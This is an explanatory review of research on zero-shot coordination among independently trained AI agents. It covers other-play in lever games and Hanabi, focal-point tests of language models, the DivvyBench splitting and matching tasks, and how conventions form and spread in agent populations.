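An election works only if the agents already share a procedure when they meet. They wouldn't need one if training alone led different developers' agents to the same convention. Self-play, the usual training method, often fails to do this because it rewards any convention that works with the agent's own copies, including ones that no outsider would guess.

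*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side by chance. Robots from the same run never crash, but robots from different runs crash half the time. Longer training doesn't help, because a robot that always swerves left already has a perfect score with its own partner. Researchers test for this problem by pairing agents from separate training runs, a method called cross-play.

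### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn its reward, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. The players have no shared names for the levers, so they can tell the levers apart only by their rewards.

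A pair of agents in self-play tries levers until both pull the same one of the nine that pay 1.0, then learns to keep pulling it. Another pair is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so agents from different pairs match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average.

Two strangers would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one of its kind and both can find it, earning 0.9 every time. The payoffs, rather than names or culture, make it a focal point. Self-play never settles on it, because a 1.0 lever always gives a higher reward within a single run. Yet the 0.9 lever would be the better choice for strangers even if its reward were only 0.2, since guessing among the other nine earns 0.11 on average.

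Training with a wide range of partners doesn't solve this. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best reply to a population of self-play agents is to guess among the 1.0 levers, because those are the ones such agents pull. Hu and colleagues tried population training on a card game, along with methods that limit how many steps ahead an agent reasons about its partner, but none of these produced agents that played well with strangers.

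### How other-play works

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, trains an agent with partners that may have different names for everything. It looks for the policies *π*₁ and *π*₂, one for each player, that maximise

average over *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *J* is the expected score and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, *φ* can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers but can't move the 0.9 lever. Training goes as follows:

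1. At the start of each episode, draw a separate random relabelling for each agent.
2. Show each agent the game under its own relabelling. One agent's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7.
3. Translate the agents' actions back into the original game and score them.
4. Update the policies with any standard learning method and start the next episode.

An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now matches its partner only one time in nine. If each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and one of the others the rest of the time, their average score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is 0.11 when *q* = 0 and reaches a maximum of 0.9 when *q* = 1. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and scored just as well when paired with agents from other runs.

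Other-play still assumes some prior agreement. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method independent designers should agree on, using the example of cars from several firms meeting in unfamiliar traffic. All the firms would have to use other-play and know the symmetries of the task. This is a weaker requirement than a shared protocol, but firms that have never spoken might not meet it.

### Scores in Hanabi

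Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and must play the cards of each colour in ascending order. They can give a limited number of hints, each telling a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. A hint can also have a private meaning. One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run understood the same hint as "play your second card". The colours are interchangeable under the rules, so other-play shuffles them.

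Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. Some agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
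| SAD and extra exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, extra exercise and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely hurt the agents' play with their own partners and greatly improved their play with strangers. The extra training exercise, used without other-play, improved play with strangers even more. Hu and colleagues think the exercise encouraged the agents to rely more on facts about the cards, which any partner can work out, and less on private signals.

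### Other-play in a splitting task

In the lever game, players succeed by pulling the same lever. If they instead had to pull different levers, the odd lever would no longer help, because both players could find it but neither would know which of them should take it. Players who choose with the same probabilities would do best by picking uniformly among all ten levers, and they would still pull the same one 10% of the time.

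The players could avoid every clash if player 1 took the odd lever and player 2 took any other. The original version of other-play allows this plan because it relabels the levers but not the players. The plan works in an experiment, where the researcher decides who is player 1, but two robots from different companies that meet at a pair of charging bays have no agreed player 1.

Treutlein and colleagues closed this loophole by relabelling the players too. The best policy may then have to be random, which rules out learning methods that look only for deterministic policies. In the passing game with a clash penalty of 1, if the cars care equally about both payoffs, this version of other-play would have each car go with probability 0.375. Hofstadter's ideal reasoners would choose the same probability if they could use dice. Other-play can find the best probability for a single meeting, but it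 can't assign the cars different roles.

If the cars meet more than once, they can assign roles based on what happened last time, as Bhaskar's players do, but cars trained separately may learn incompatible rules for doing so.

### The tie-breaking objection

The main objection to other-play is that it can produce several equally good policies that don't work together. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. The players gain a point when their choices match and lose one when they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before making the second. The paper shows that swapping the names of one player's levers turns this into a game that rewards choosing different levers. The two games are therefore the same problem for players who have no shared names for the levers.

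In the splitting version, two robots choose between two charging bays on two successive days. They gain a point on each day they take different bays and lose one on each day they clash. On the first day they can only choose at random. If they clash, they choose at random again. If they split, they have two equally good plans for the second day:

- Keep: each robot returns to the bay it had.
- Swap: each robot takes the other's bay.

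Two robots that follow the same plan average 0.5 points. Half the time they split on both days and score 2, and the other half they lose a point on the first day and average 0 on the second. But if one robot keeps and the other swaps, they always clash after a successful first day, and their average falls to −0.5. If half of all training runs learn each plan, robots from different runs average 0, the same as choosing at random on both days. In the experiments, other-play learned both plans equally well.

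The same problem may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi scored over 8 points lower with strangers than with their own partners. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all the colours alike, so shuffling them can't remove it.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that each developer train several policies, score them with a shared tie-breaking function and use the highest-scoring one. Their function was a neural network with random weights that every developer generates from the same seed. They proved that this method is the best possible under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, and it came close to the best possible scores in two small games.

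They then objected that their own solution relies on sharing an arbitrary function, which is the kind of prior agreement that training was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers who can agree on a seed could just as well agree that the lower number plate goes first, which would settle the first meeting too.

A natural preference for simple behaviour might lead developers to "keep" without any agreement. But in another game, no tie-breaking function gives a sensible result. One player has an unrelated extra task in the last round, and other-play uses this difference to decide which player should change levers after a failed match. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer the players to randomise. They propose a stricter test in which developers may share general ideas but not code, settings or seeds, though they admit the line between what can and can't be shared is vague.

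More options can remove the ambiguity in a matching task. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, studied a two-round matching game with three levers. If the players match in the first round, they repeat their choice, because there are two unused levers and they couldn't tell which to switch to. If they don't match, exactly one lever is unused and both can switch to it. They match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second. A third option doesn't help this way in a splitting task. After two robots have taken different bays out of three, "keep" and "swap" are still equally good and incompatible.

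### Better ways to ignore labels

Other-play encourages an agent to treat all the colours alike but doesn't guarantee it. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) designed the agent to guarantee it. Their method shuffles the colours in what the agent sees, computes the probability of each action, reverses the shuffle and averages the results over a set of shuffles. Agents that used 10 of the 120 possible shuffles scored 16.08 with one another, compared with 15.32 for other-play. The other-play agents were the ones from 2020, which also differed from one another in network design, so their task may have been slightly harder.

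The averaging also works on agents that are already trained. It raised the cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 3.61, and that of agents trained by off-belief learning from 23.77 to 23.89. Off-belief learning discourages private meanings by having agents interpret past moves as if a simpler policy had made them. The small gain for SAD suggests that colour conventions are only part of the reason its agents score poorly in cross-play. In a splitting task, averaging "always take the left bay" with its mirror image gives a random choice between the two bays, so this method can't assign roles either.

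In their 2025 paper, Muglich and colleagues removed the need to know the symmetries in advance. They look for changes to an agent's observations and actions that turn one good policy into another that scores equally well, even if the rules treat the two policies differently. For example, matching on one option might earn a point at once, while matching on another earns it one step later. Swapping the options changes when the agents score but not their total. Each developer trains a few self-play agents, learns a set of these changes from them and uses the set in other-play.

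In Hanabi, agents trained by IPPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play scored 8.61 with all 120 colour shuffles and 21.64 with just 11 learned changes. The results were much weaker in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The average cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the gap between cross-play and play with their own partners narrowed mainly because the agents' score with their own partners fell from 162 to 28.

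A simpler method does better still in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave agents an unusually large reward for keeping their choices random during training. They proved that, for an idealised form of training, a large enough reward makes every run end with the same policy, one that treats symmetric options alike. After training, they made each agent always take its most probable action. Ordinary IPPO agents trained this way played better with agents from other runs than agents from any of the earlier specialised methods did.

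One of their examples shows why rewarding randomness works. Two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play agents settle on the first or second action, so they average 0 when paired with agents from other runs. With a large enough reward for randomness, all agents learn to choose the third action and earn 1 with any partner.

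Two cars at a gap have no such safe action, because if both yield, they are deadlocked. Making the agents greedy is also risky in a splitting task. If training leaves each car with a 51% chance of going, they pass about half the time, but their greedy versions both go every time. Forkel and colleagues also found two environments in which a reward large enough to make every run agree produced very poor policies.

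### Training for partners with fixed habits

The methods described so far assume that the stranger has also learned to avoid arbitrary conventions. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the stranger has a convention and train an agent to adapt to it, in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Their method relabels the agent's observations and actions as it practises with a small pool of partners. A partner that always hints red then looks to the agent like one that always hints blue, so a few partners can stand in for many.

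The test used ten equal levers over two rounds. Each partner always pulled one particular lever, and the agent saw the partner's first choice before the second round. The training pool contained five partners, each with a different lever.

- An ordinary agent learned to guess among those five levers and then copy its partner, for an average of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. When it met partners covering all ten levers, it had learned to copy only half of them, and its average fell to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.
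- An agent trained with relabelling learned to copy any lever, so it averaged 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with both groups.

In Hanabi, agents that had trained with six SAD partners scored 13.09 with unfamiliar SAD partners, and relabelling raised this to 15.40. Hammond and colleagues also tested these agents with partners from different training algorithms, which is closer to a real meeting between strangers. Relabelling raised the score with other-play partners from 15.69 to 17.72, but lowered it with partners from off-belief learning, so preparing an agent for one kind of stranger can make it worse with another. The score probably fell because the agents had learned to avoid colour hints, whose meaning varied between partners, while off-belief agents rely on colour hints for about 65% of the cards they play.

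This approach could work well in a splitting task if the partner's habit is fixed. A robot that sees the other take the left bay every day can take the right one. But if both robots have learned to adapt, they may change bays at the same time.

### Sharing attention or random numbers

An agent that ignores labels may need information from the encounter itself to choose. The method in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) is based on how people often agree on an object by watching where the other person looks. Each agent receives its partner's attention map, which shows how much weight the partner's neural network gives to each part of the scene. Training combines other-play with an extra objective that draws each agent's attention towards the objects its partner will attend to next.

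In the simplest test, two agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards, and then each picks a card privately. Agents from different self-play runs matched 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Other-play agents also matched only 20% of the time, even with their own training partners, because no card stood out. With shared attention, agents from different runs matched 82% of the time. Removing other-play, the shared maps or the extra objective lowered the match rate to chance.

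The gains in harder games were smaller. In a foraging game where both agents must pick up the same apple, the cross-play score was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for IPPO. In OvercookedV2 it was 132, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for the high-randomness method. The difference between 132 and 125 is within the margin of error.

Cars from two companies can't see each other's attention maps. Sharing them would require a radio link and a common format, which amounts to a protocol. The training also draws both agents towards the same object, but a splitting task requires them to choose different ones. Benintendi and colleagues leave the division of labour to future work.

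*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* deals with splitting directly. Its agents learn to use a random ranking that changes at every step:

1. Each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the others.
2. Each agent ignores every agent with a lower number than its own.
3. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the task, while the agent with the lowest takes all the others into account.

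Two agents that had to choose different actions out of two succeeded every time, as did three agents with three actions. Most other methods succeeded 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three when the agents chose at random from their learned probabilities, and never when the agents always chose the most probable action. One other method also succeeded every time, but only by making the agents act in a fixed order that someone has to supply. Replacing the ranking with unstructured noise reduced success to 50% and 22%, so the agents needed the order the ranking gave them, not just its randomness.

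The ranking mattered less when the agents already had different surroundings to distinguish them. In a game where food reappeared at random places, agents did about as well without the ranking. It was also hard to learn to use. Training failed with five agents and five actions, and a policy that had learned with two agents and three actions failed every time with three agents.

All the agents in these tests were copies of one policy. Agents from different developers would need to share the broadcast and, as in an election, agree on what a high number means.

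### How different were the strangers?

Most of these "strangers" came from the same laboratory and the same computer program, and usually differed only in the random seed used in training.

| Method | What differed between partners | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | Seed and network design, plus a test with people | Levers, Hanabi |
| Other-play with tie-breaking | Seed | Levers |
| Equivariant networks | Mostly seed | Hanabi |
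| Symmetry-breaking augmentations | Seed, and in some tests the training algorithm | Levers, Hanabi |
| Expected return symmetries | Seed and the symmetries each agent had learned | Levers, Hanabi, Overcooked V2 |
| High randomness in training | Seed | Hanabi, Overcooked, Yokai |
| Shared attention | Seed | Cards, foraging, OvercookedV2 |
| Random ranking | Nothing, since the agents were copies | Splitting games, navigation, combat |

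None of these studies paired agents built independently by different developers. Hammond and colleagues came closest, because some of their partners were ready-made agents published by another team, but they based their own agents on that team's code. Only the random-ranking work focused on splitting. Differences in network design already make the task harder. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment, other-play agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but scores dropped as the networks became more complex and new strategies appeared.

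People are the most independent partners in any of these experiments. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and had each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their seed, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The other-play agent came from a group that had averaged 22.07 in cross-play, and it averaged 15.75 with people. Some of the drop must reflect the players' own mistakes, but the self-play agent lost far more points than the other-play agent with the same people, a difference that was mostly absent from the scores across seeds.

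## Can agents find a convention on the spot?

Two people who have never practised together often coordinate by picking what seems obvious or repeating what worked last time. Agents from different developers could do the same without any joint training, using the scene in front of them and their past encounters.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling described the first source in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 without talking, and both win a prize if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. People do much better, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. Those numbers stand out, and each player expects the other to notice this. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It is no better than the other options under the rules or the prize, so it helps only players who find the same things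 obvious.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find the same things obvious as people do. It reused 28 questions that earlier researchers put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists a few options, such as Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The player has to pick any option, guess a partner's choice, or try to choose the same option as the partner. The main comparison covered seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI.

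The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, 2.5 means half of all pairs match, and 5 means they all do. The table gives average scores when players had to choose the same option as their partner. In the last two columns, both partners come from the same model family.

| Questions | People | Llama (Meta) | Qwen (Alibaba) |
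|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, with cultural prompt | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, with cultural prompt | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the group stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from one family matched each other more often than models in the mixed group did, so part of their success comes from sharing a developer.

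### What stands out to a model

The models did worst where people relied on everyday knowledge. In one question, the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Nearly all the people who were trying to match chose money, and they scored 4.33, meaning 87% of pairs matched. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or 54%. They did slightly better (2.80) when the instructions didn't ask them to coordinate.

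From the list of places, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. Taking the first option works only if the partner sees the list in the same order. From a list of years, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then took the first option anyway.

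Two prompts helped on some questions. The cultural prompt told the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham. This raised the models' score to 4.74 on a question about times of the week, because nearly all of them now chose Saturday night, as people do, but it didn't help with the list of places. The other prompt told the model to choose the most distinctive option. On the list of places, this led the models to Ontario, the only place listed outside the United States, and they scored about as well as people. But the same prompt lowered Qwen's average on the Nottingham questions from 2.14 to 1.69. An agent that meets a stranger would need to know in advance which prompt suits the situation.

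A situation can also have two focal points. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had models write programs to play a game in which one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff, although either choice would have worked if both models had made it.

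### How a focal point can block a splitting task

A focal point draws agents to the same option, so it makes matching easier and splitting harder. If two agents each independently choose the obvious one of two options 90% of the time, they match in 82% of attempts and split in 18%.

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, DivvyBench, gives two agents ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. In each step, both agents choose a target simultaneously, without exchanging messages. In the splitting version, a target counts as cleared only if exactly one agent chooses it. In the matching version, both must choose it in the same step.

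Copies that reasoned about the scene and took the most useful action completed 41% of splitting runs and 97% of matching runs. When Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the same list of targets in reverse order, success rose to 95% for splitting and fell to zero for matching. The first item on the list had been the focal point, so reversing one list gave the agents different focal points.

A focal point can help agents divide options between them if it assigns options to agents, as "each agent takes whatever is nearest" does, instead of singling out one option for everyone. Aharon and colleagues tested a game in which two players each have a square on a board and privately decide who should get each of several discs. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. The obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player, and GPT-oss-120B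 behaved much like a program following that rule.

Over ten boards, pairs of people earned about 51 points between them, and a language model paired with people's recorded choices earned about 61. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42. This is rare evidence of a model dividing things up successfully with a very different partner. But the rule works only when distances are unequal, so it can't help two robots standing midway between two charging bays.

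### Conventions that only seem natural

Language models often treat an arbitrary convention as the obvious one. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light that Bob sees. Bob then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

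"Light on" could mean either "cat" or "dog", so agents with no shared convention do best if Alice removes the wall, even though this loses 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that nothing favoured either meaning but still used "light on" to mean "cat" to avoid the penalty. GPT-5.2, as Bob, read it as "dog" and called that the natural convention. Pairs of models from different companies averaged well below the safe score from removing the wall.

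When Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It usually switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal. A model with a stable idea of what is natural could have used the information about its partner to earn the full 10 points, much as Hofstadter's superrational players rely on being alike.

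They also tried a shared instruction to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or interchangeable roles. With this instruction, models from different companies consistently removed the wall. But a splitting task often can't be solved without assigning roles arbitrarily. In another of their games, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Without the instruction, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of runs, mostly because the bridge collapsed. With the instruction, the bridge never collapsed, but failures rose to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first.

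Copies did much better in a version of the passing game, in which two agents swap ends of a tunnel with a narrow tile in the middle. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of runs. These agents weren't fully symmetric, because each had a role and one started at the left end of the tunnel while the other started at the right. They could also try again after a blocked move. A run counted as a failure only if it took at least 20 turns, which is lenient for a crossing that takes six.

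### Reading a division of labour from the scene

In DivvyBench, each agent has a public role, Leader or Follower. The label alone doesn't solve the splitting task, because it doesn't specify which targets belong to the Leader. Without random sampling, copies that had no special reasoning method completed no splitting runs, with or without roles. Raising the temperature led them to split the targets only some of the time and made them worse at matching.

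Asking each agent to predict what its partner will do helped with splitting but made matching less reliable. When several targets are equally obvious, each agent makes its own guess, and the guesses may differ.

Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Theory of Scene, in which each agent works out the whole team's division of labour from what both can see. The prompt asks the agent to do the following:

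1. Check whether the roles already divide the work. If they do, get on with your own part.
2. If they don't, decide what each target requires: all the agents together, exactly one agent, or several stages in order.
3. Put the targets in an order that the other agent can also work out, such as their order on the list.
4. If a target needs everyone, take the first one in that order. If each target needs one agent, take the share that goes with your role.

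In one run, a table held four heavy balls, which the agents had to lift together, and four light ones, which they had to divide. Both agents started with red, the first heavy ball. When only light balls remained, they divided them by role, and the Leader took orange, the first on the list.

The table shows how often pairs of copies cleared all eight targets. Each figure for a single task comes from 150 runs. "Mixed" means half the targets needed both agents and half needed only one. All the agents had public roles.

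| Method | Splitting | Matching | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The agents that predicted what their partner would do had the same information as those using Theory of Scene. Adding the questions about roles and targets to the prediction prompt raised splitting to 89% but lowered matching to 69%, because the agents still acted on their predictions. Removing the question about what each target requires did the most harm in the mixed task, where success fell to 18%.

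The splitting task has a ten-step limit, and one agent working alone would need only eight, so a pair could pass every time if the Leader took everything and the Follower waited. The success rate therefore measures whether the agents stay out of each other's way, not how well they share the work. The proportion of wasted steps is more informative, and Theory of Scene did well on that too, with 15% of steps wasted in the splitting task compared with 36% for prediction.

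The method also helped five agents share a resource that regrows after each harvest. The resource lasted for 85% of the rounds on average, compared with 32% when agents predicted one another. But some runs collapsed after many good rounds because the agents made a single mistake, dividing up the entire resource instead of the half they could safely take.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

Theory of Scene needs the public role, an asymmetry that both agents know about and somebody else has supplied, because the method doesn't create a difference between them. Yuan and colleagues' identical copies were using this method when they completed only 0.7% of splitting runs, without roles and with random sampling off. With roles, they completed every run. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without roles brought success to only 11%. Labelling the agents A0 and A1 gave 93% with sampling off. "Leader"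 and "Follower" carry no more information than A0 and A1, but they probably make it more obvious who should take the first target.

Two cars at a gap have no such labels, so they would need a priority rule to assign the roles. Both agents receive the same prompt, which also contains the rule for dividing the targets. Two companies would have to adopt that prompt, or one close to it, before their agents met.

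Agents given the same prompt can coordinate even if they run on different models. Yuan and colleagues paired their main model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, with Google's Gemma-4-26B, and the pair completed every run. When they paired it with a smaller Qwen model, the agents completed 98.2% of runs. The best of the other methods completed 84% of runs with the Gemma pairing.

The agents also don't need to see the scene in exactly the same way. When the lists were in different orders, Theory of Scene still completed more than 80% of the mixed runs, while no other method exceeded 12%. The agents often switched to alphabetical order, which each could work out alone. But alphabetical order depends on language. As Hayler and colleagues point out, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

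### Using the first success as a precedent

If nothing in the scene distinguishes the agents, they can break the symmetry by choosing at random until they succeed, then using that first success as a shared precedent. This is the central idea of Crawford and Haller's 1990 paper on players who have no common names for their options.

Here is how it works in the passing game, if each car tosses a fair coin and goes on heads:

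1. First meeting, round 1: both toss tails and yield.
2. Round 2: both toss heads, go, and have to back up.
3. Round 3: A tosses heads and B tosses tails, so A goes first.
4. Second meeting: neither car tosses. If their rule is to repeat, A goes first again. If their rule is to alternate, B goes first.
5. Third meeting: A goes first under either rule.

The cars need to randomise only once, but they have to recognise each other, remember what happened, and treat the new gap as the same kind of situation as the old one. Alternating also requires them to count the same meetings. If A counts a brief encounter that B ignores, they will disagree about whose turn is next, and both will go or both will wait. Repeating the original order is more robust, because a missed meeting doesn't change it.

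A failed attempt to coordinate can still provide a precedent. Suppose two players have ten rounds to match on one of five identical levers. If they choose at random until they match and then keep that lever, they average 6.4 matches. If they can see each other's choices, they can raise the average to 8.4. When the first round fails, the two levers they pulled are now distinguishable from the other three, so both players can choose at random between those two until they match.

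Hayler and colleagues had two models play this lever game with copies of themselves. Each player saw its own private numbering of the levers. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1 matches and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with new labels, Grok scored 96 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 83, well above the 50 they would have earned by playing safe. These models can evidently build on past rounds, at least when playing with copies of themselves.

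Part of this success came from the labels, because a pair that guessed in the first round and made no mistakes after that would average 90. When Hayler and colleagues hid the link between the button Alice pressed and the signal Bob saw, the scores fell to 82 and 77. A misunderstanding can also be awkward to repair. If Bob misreads a signal, either he or Alice should change its meaning, but not both, so fixing a failed match is itself a splitting task. When told to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents played safe in almost every round, which removed nearly all of these gains.

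### Can language models take turns?

Alternating was hard for an earlier generation of models. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Two cars would face the same game if each had to name the car that goes first and they could pass only if their answers matched.

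GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people commonly do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so the two failed to match whenever the program chose the other option. Changing the names, order and payoffs of the options made no difference.

GPT-4 could recognise the pattern but didn't act on it. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it predicted as an outside observer. When they told it to make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in round 6.

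Prediction helped here but was unreliable in DivvyBench because the partners were different. The alternating program follows the same pattern whatever GPT-4 does, so GPT-4 can learn to predict it, but a copy that is also predicting and adjusting has no fixed pattern to learn. The prompt may therefore work well with a partner that has settled habits and badly with one that is just as adaptable. Akata and colleagues added games with human players for the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

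Later models varied widely in the same kind of game. According to *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the last round, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. Coordinating doesn't necessarily mean taking turns, since a pair that always chooses one player's favourite is also perfectly coordinated.

### Conventions in a population

A robotaxi meets many other cars, so a precedent between two of them is useful mainly if it spreads. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language models at random from a population and rewarded a pair when both chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent games and could not see the group as a whole, yet the population settled on a single name without a leader.

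Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference for them, so testing a single agent would not reveal which convention a population will adopt. Once a convention was established, if enough agents kept using a different name regardless of what the others used, the rest eventually switched to that name. The number needed depended on the model and the names involved.

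Each population consisted of copies of one model, and the agents only had to choose the same name. A convention for narrow streets would also have to assign roles, as "uphill goes first" does. Still, the results suggest that a company with a large fleet and a fixed habit could impose that habit on everyone else, even if it was a bad one.

### Speed against fairness

Agents can settle on a convention quickly by repeating whatever worked first, but one chance outcome then decides who always yields. If companies share precedents across their fleets, a single coin toss between two cars could decide which brand yields in every later meeting.

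Cigler and Faltings spread the luck more evenly in their work on wireless devices that share channels, including *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2013). All the devices observe a common signal, such as the last digit of a public clock, and learn a separate convention for each value. With two devices and one channel, it works like this:

1. Both devices begin by claiming the channel for every signal value.
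2. When they collide, each gives up its claim for the current value with a certain probability.
3. A device without a claim listens, and claims the channel for that value if it finds the channel free.
4. Once only one device claims the channel for a value, it keeps it whenever that value comes up.

The devices settle whose turn each signal value indicates through their own collisions, so they don't have to agree in advance that, for example, even digits belong to one of them. More signal values generally make the result fairer but take longer to learn. If each device gives up its claim half the time, settling each value takes two collisions on average. Ten values therefore take an average of 20 collisions. The chance that one device wins all ten is only 0.2%, but the chance that one wins eight or more is 11%. The proofs assume that every device follows this procedure. Collisions also do little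 harm on a radio channel, whereas cars would need a safer way to learn.

| Rule for two agents | Ties to break by chance | Who goes first later | What they must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss every time | One per meeting | Each about half the time | Nothing |
| Repeat the first success | One | Always the first winner | The rule and a memory of the winner |
| Learn for each of ten signal values | Ten | Usually a mixture | The rule and the signal |
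| Alternate | One | Each exactly half the time | The rule and an identical count |

An unfair precedent can still be better for the loser than tossing coins at every meeting. In the passing game, a car that always yields gets 1 per meeting. If both cars toss fair coins at every meeting and each loses 1 in a clash, each averages 1.5 for getting through but loses 0.5 to clashes, so it also ends up with 1 but takes longer to get through. If the clash penalty is larger, always yielding is better than tossing fair coins. If the cars instead go less often, at the equilibrium probability for repeated attempts, each averages exactly 1 whatever the penalty, so a car that always yields loses nothing and gets through sooner.

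Alternating would give each car 1.5, so the company whose cars always yield has a reason to challenge the precedent. Without a way to negotiate, its cars can challenge it only by going when they would normally yield, and the other company's cars will be going then too.

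## What happens when the two sides use different methods?

Most of the remedies so far assume that both sides use the same method. Companies that haven't coordinated will often choose different ones, so a car that follows a ranking may meet one that decides at random, or one that simply goes.

### Five drivers at one gap

Suppose two cars repeat the passing game, step by step, until exactly one of them goes. After a clash, they back up and try again. Each car has one of five drivers:

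- One always yields.
- One always goes.
- One waits three steps, goes on the fourth, and starts counting again if the other car blocks it.
- One tosses a fair coin in every step and goes on heads.
- One follows a private ranking that only its developer knows, such as "the car with the larger battery goes first". It ranks itself first in half of its meetings and sticks to that for the whole meeting.

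The table shows the average number of steps until the cars pass. "1 or never" means the cars are equally likely to pass in the first step or stay stuck forever.

| | Always yields | Always goes | Waits three steps | Fair coin | Private ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | Never | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 or never |
| Always goes | 1 | Never | 1 | 2 | 1 or never |
| Waits three steps | 4 | 1 | Never | 2 | 2.5 |
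| Fair coin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Private ranking | 1 or never | 1 or never | 2.5 | 2 | 1 or never |

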